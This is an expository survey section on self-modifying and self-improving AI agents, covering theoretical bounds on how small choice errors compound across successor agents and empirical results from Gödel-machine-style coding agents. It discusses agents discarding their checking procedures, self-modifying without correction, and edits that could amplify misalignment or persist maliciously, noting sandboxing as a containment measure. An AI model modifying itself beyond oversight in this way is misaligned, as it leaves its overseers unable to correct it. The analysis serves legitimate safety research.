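Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues applies to agents that always find an option with the highest value, which no real agent can do. Tětek and colleagues used the same model of self-modification to work out how much value an agent can lose when it falls slightly short. They found that the loss from small mistakes in choosing can grow exponentially as one successor replaces another, but is fixed if the mistakes are in what the agent knows or wants.

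### Four kinds of imperfection

Their measure of loss is the best value still attainable at some later step minus the value the agent will actually get from there. Discounting starts at that later step, so a disaster at step 100 counts in full. The table assumes γ = 0.9, an error of ε = 0.01 and utilities between 0 and 1, so no loss can exceed 10.

| Imperfection | What is wrong | Largest loss after t steps |
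|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | The agent accepts any option within ε of the best | 0.01/0.9ᵗ, up to 10 |
| Misalignment | Its utility function is off by up to ε at each step | 0.2 |
| Wrong world model | Its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε | Less than 2 |
| Impatience | Its discount factor is too small | Depends on the two discount factors, not on t |

The agents in the last three rows maximise perfectly by their own standards, so Theorem 16 applies to them with their own utility function, world model and discount factor. Every policy they later adopt is optimal by the same slightly wrong standards, so the limit on their losses stays the same however many times they change policy.

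If an agent misjudges the value of every policy by at most δ, it loses at most 2δ, because it might overrate the policy it picks by δ and underrate the best one by δ. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step misjudges a policy's total value by at most 0.01/(1−0.9) = 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2. It loses exactly this much if one action is worth 1 a step and another 0.98, but it rates both at 0.99 and always takes the worse one. Errors in the world model cause larger losses because they accumulate. If the model's error is 0.01 at each step, a forecast n steps ahead can be wrong with probability up to 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and only discounting keeps the total loss small.

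Random errors are not much better than worst-case ones. If each utility judgement is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or too low, the expected loss can be 0.05, a quarter of the worst case. This is because an agent that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one it overrates.

A loss that does not grow can still be very large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It values earning 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards at 5.2, and earning nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after at 4.8, so it prefers the first option. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

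### How ε becomes ε/γᵗ

An agent that chooses imperfectly has no such ceiling below the maximum. Suppose that the policy in force after t steps will lose δ compared with the best policy from that point. At the start, the agent discounts this loss t times, so it counts as only γᵗδ. If the agent makes no other mistakes, it can accept this future as long as

γᵗ · δ ≤ ε, or equivalently δ ≤ ε/γᵗ

Tětek and colleagues number the first step 1, so their exponent is t−1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.03 after 10 steps, 0.68 after 40 and 5.6 after 60. It doubles about every six and a half steps until it reaches the maximum of 10.

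That happens after 66 steps. A chain of successors that earns the maximum reward of 1 at each of the first 66 steps and nothing afterwards loses 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, as judged at the start. This loss is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the agent may accept the chain.

Choosing successors more carefully delays the failure only slightly. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones it by 22 steps. Having more patient agents helps more. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the chain has to act perfectly for 917 steps.

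The limit of ε/γᵗ applies to the average over possible percepts, so a single unlucky run can go wrong much sooner. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a warning light comes on after the first step with probability 1 in 1,000. One possible successor acts perfectly unless it sees the light, in which case it earns nothing from the second step onward. Its expected loss is only 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.009, so the agent may accept it.

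When ε is 0, the permitted loss is 0 at every step, which gives a short new proof of Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues prove only that the result holds with probability 1, and say that the original wording, which covers every sequence of percepts, is too strong. The difference matters only for percepts to which the belief assigns probability 0, and their model excludes these.

### Why the per-step bound does not help

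As an earlier section showed, a policy whose action is within ε of the best at every history loses at most ε/(1−γ) in total. Here that would be 0.1, yet the chain loses 10 from the 67th step onwards. The two results are compatible because the bound requires a small gap at *every* later history, and the agent checked its successors only from its starting point. They need not meet the same standard when their own turn comes.

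In the 66-step chain, the second policy already fails the standard, because the collapse is one step closer and the resulting loss is 0.0106, which is above the tolerance. An agent that kept judging its options at every step could reject the chain there. But the original agent has handed over control, and its successor may have no such standard.

Agents that cannot modify themselves therefore differ less from self-modifying agents than they seem to. Any chain of successors is equivalent to one ordinary policy, so a fixed policy can also work perfectly for 66 steps and then stop. Tětek and colleagues describe an imperfect maximiser as one that stays within ε of the best in any situation it could reach, but their theorem about self-modifying agents requires this only at the start. The danger is that an agent loses the procedure that keeps checking, and self-modification is one way this can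 happen.

Accepting only successors that are near-optimal at every later history restores the per-step bound. However, the agent would then have to examine distant situations that hardly affect its present estimate of value, and an agent with limited computing power has good reason to neglect them.

None of this loses more than 0.01 of value by the agent's own discounted standard. But it matters if the designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues consider likely. Their result describes the worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody corrects it. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, although they point out that its reasoning about those errors would be equally unreliable.

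### Tests in place of proofs

People who build self-improving software can rarely prove that a change will help, so they test it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. It drops the Gödel machine's requirement of proof because even a simple change, such as an extra testing tool, may help one model and confuse another. The language model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite only the code around it, known as the scaffold, which contains the model's instructions, tools and working routine.

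The process starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of agents. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed outer program picks a parent at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code to create a child. The outer program tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

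The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from Python software projects, rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. A larger rise on those 50 tasks is normal when a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. The improvements included more precise file editing and a routine that makes several attempts and has another model pick the best.

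Both the self-modification and the archive seem to matter. Progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote all the changes. Without the archive, each new agent replaced the last, and one bad change made later improvements harder. In the best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench, a child scored below its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only higher-scoring successors would have rejected both children and never reached the best agent.

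### Rating an agent by its descendants

The dips suggest that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what it will lead to. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, test this idea and build a search around it. They borrow the biological term clade for an agent together with all its descendants, and define **clade metaproductivity**, CMP, as

CMP(a) = E[ highest U(a′) among the agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

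where U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. (This form assumes that the search correctly identifies the best agent at the end.) Their system estimates CMP by pooling test results across the clade. If an agent has passed 4 tests out of 10 and its descendants have passed 30 out of 50, the estimate is 34/60, or 57%. To choose a parent, the system uses Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate for each clade and expanding the agent with the highest draw.

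Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to run a Gödel machine under simplified conditions: only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none. The machine holds only a parent and its child, and chooses which to continue from. It cannot return to an agent it has dropped, so every agent it might end up with belongs to the clade of the one it chooses. The CMP of each option is therefore its action value, Q.

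This Q still depends on how the machine will choose later, as in the definition of a self-consistent policy. The fixed budget removes the circularity, because the last choice only compares two scores and backward induction then determines the earlier ones. The theorem does not cover the practical system, which keeps a whole archive and uses pooled success rates. Nobody has bounded how far those rates can be from the true CMP.

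Wang and colleagues measured how well different scores predict an agent's potential by comparing them with the best success rate among the agent's descendants. Their comparison includes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that always modifies its best-scoring agent so far. The table shows the correlations, weighted towards estimates based on more tests.

| Score that guides the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
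|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled score of its clade, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The first two rows support the claim that an agent's own score is a weak predictor. The third is harder to interpret because the pooled score uses descendants' results, which do not exist when an agent is new. Wang and colleagues excluded only the branch containing the best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself. Each system's figures also come from its own search, so they describe different sets of agents. Without the weighting, the pooled score's correlation on SWE-bench Verified is only 0.51, compared with 0.44 and 0.41 for the agents' own scores.

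In a comparison on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all three systems started from an agent that solved 40.0%. Allowed 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. SICA reached 50.0% but ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The first two differed by only two tasks, both here and on Polyglot. The difference in computing time is clearer. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, partly because the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%.

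### Results from 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but give agents more evidence when they edit themselves. Earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt at a task. Theirs can also show another agent's attempt at the same task, or several of the agent's own attempts at different tasks so that it can look for a recurring weakness. They ran both machines with a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a budget of 200 tests.

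| System and language model | First agent on SWE-bench Verified | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |

On Polyglot, the same two systems went from 50.8% to 77.9% and 93.2% respectively. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the published scores together and notes that the 50.0% and the 56.7% came from different language models. The choice of model matters so much that, with Qwen, the unmodified first agent already outscored the best agent of the earlier Huxley-Gödel run. Only the rise within each row therefore measures self-improvement.

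### What these systems keep of the definition

Like Hibbard's agent, all these systems search over successors, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine and later systems based on it also value an agent through its descendants. Hibbard's Q depends on the successor that actually takes over, while CMP takes the best of many descendants, because the search can go back to any agent in the archive. Under CMP, an agent with one excellent descendant therefore scores well however many of its other descendants are broken. An agent acting in the world has no archive to go back to, so a broken successor lowers its value in full.

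Each parent writes its child, but the outer program decides which agents produce more offspring, much as someone outside the agent picks the initial program in Orseau and Ring's definition. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that generates the changes, but in their main experiments the methods for choosing parents and testing children remain fixed. Across five runs, the median success rate on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also moved agents to a new domain, choosing those whose descendants had improved most, with a discount for each generation the improvement took. They state that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

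No system in this group has a fixed utility function over histories. An agent's score is its success rate on separate tests, so lasting effects on its surroundings do not count. The scoring rule may also change during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the programs that grade the agents as well as the agents. Each grader stays fixed for one stretch of the search, called an epoch. A challenger can replace it at the end of the epoch by scoring higher on a fixed set of reliable judgements, such as human grades, and the search then deletes the old grader's scores. With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE coding benchmark, against 75.0% when the scoring rule stayed fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's theory applies only within each epoch.

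Measurement errors can make a new grader worse than the old one. If every grader's measured quality is within η of its true quality, a replacement can lower true quality by at most 2η, by the same argument as for misjudged policies. If the search measured the graders afresh each time, this loss could recur at every replacement. The total loss would then grow in proportion to the number of replacements, not exponentially, because the search does not discount later epochs.

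Finding the exact argmax is also infeasible, because each search tries only a tiny fraction of possible programs and compares noisy scores. If 80 agents each had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, luck alone would give the best of them a score of about 65%. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore retests its leading agents on up to 200 tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects its final agent using a pessimistic estimate of each agent's success rate.

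Repeated testing prevents the decline that Tětek and colleagues describe, but only in the qualities the tests measure. A child in the 66th generation faces the same tests as one in the first, and a collapse counts just as heavily. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

Even coding ability may not carry over to new tasks. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had gained 27 percentage points on Polyglot, but it solved only 13.3% of the new tasks, down from 16.7% for the first agent. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent improved to 26.7%. But Liu and colleagues say that better evidence does not guarantee a correct edit. They run their agents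 in isolated containers without network access, because a faulty or malicious edit can persist in descendants.
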